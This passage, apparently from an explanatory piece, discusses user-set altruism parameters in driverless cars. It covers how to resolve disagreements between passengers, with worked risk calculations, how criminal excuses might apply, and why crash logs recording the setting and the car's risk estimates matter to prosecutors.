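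It also argues that people should keep the final choice. Its example is a father whose car protects him by hitting his son, when he would rather have died. An altruistic setting would let him make that choice, but a company might not want to offer one. If a rider volunteered to die and did, it is unclear whether any of the code's exceptions would apply, so the company might have to compensate his family for a sacrifice he chose.

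Passengers may also disagree about the setting. Suppose one of two passengers sets x to 0.8 and the other to 0.3. Steering gives each of them a 50 per cent risk of dying, while holding course gives each of two pedestrians a 90 per cent risk. If the car averages the settings, x is 0.55, and the weighted risks are 0.55 for steering and 0.81 for holding course, so it steers. If it instead weights each passenger by his own setting, the first counts as 4 strangers and the second as about 0.43. The expected loss from steering is then 0.5 × 4.43, or about 2.2 strangers' lives, compared with 1.8 for holding course, so the car holds course.

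Averaging the passengers' settings exposes a selfish passenger to a risk he refused, while keeping their values separate makes an altruistic passenger part of a killing he tried to prevent. Section 35 complicates this further, because it might excuse a mother who protects her daughter but not a rider who protects a stranger in the next seat. A simple solution would be to allow personal settings only when one adult is on board, and to use a legal default otherwise.

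Courts will need to know what the setting was. *Driverless Cars and the Future of Criminal Liability*, a page by the law firm Reeds, predicts that investigations will rely less on eyewitnesses and more on software logs and vehicle data. A useful log would show who selected the setting and when, whether the software changed it to comply with a cap, and what risks the car estimated just before the crash. Without this information, an investigator could not tell whether a car hit a pedestrian because its user chose a selfish setting or because it failed to detect the pedestrian despite an altruistic one.

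The estimates also show whether the setting made any difference. In the example with the 2 per cent risk, an impartial car would have steered, so the user's choice of 0.99 led to the death. But if steering had been certain to kill the user and holding course had given the pedestrian a 50 per cent risk, an impartial car would also have held its course. A prosecutor who saw only the 0.99 might then blame the user for a death that his setting did not cause.
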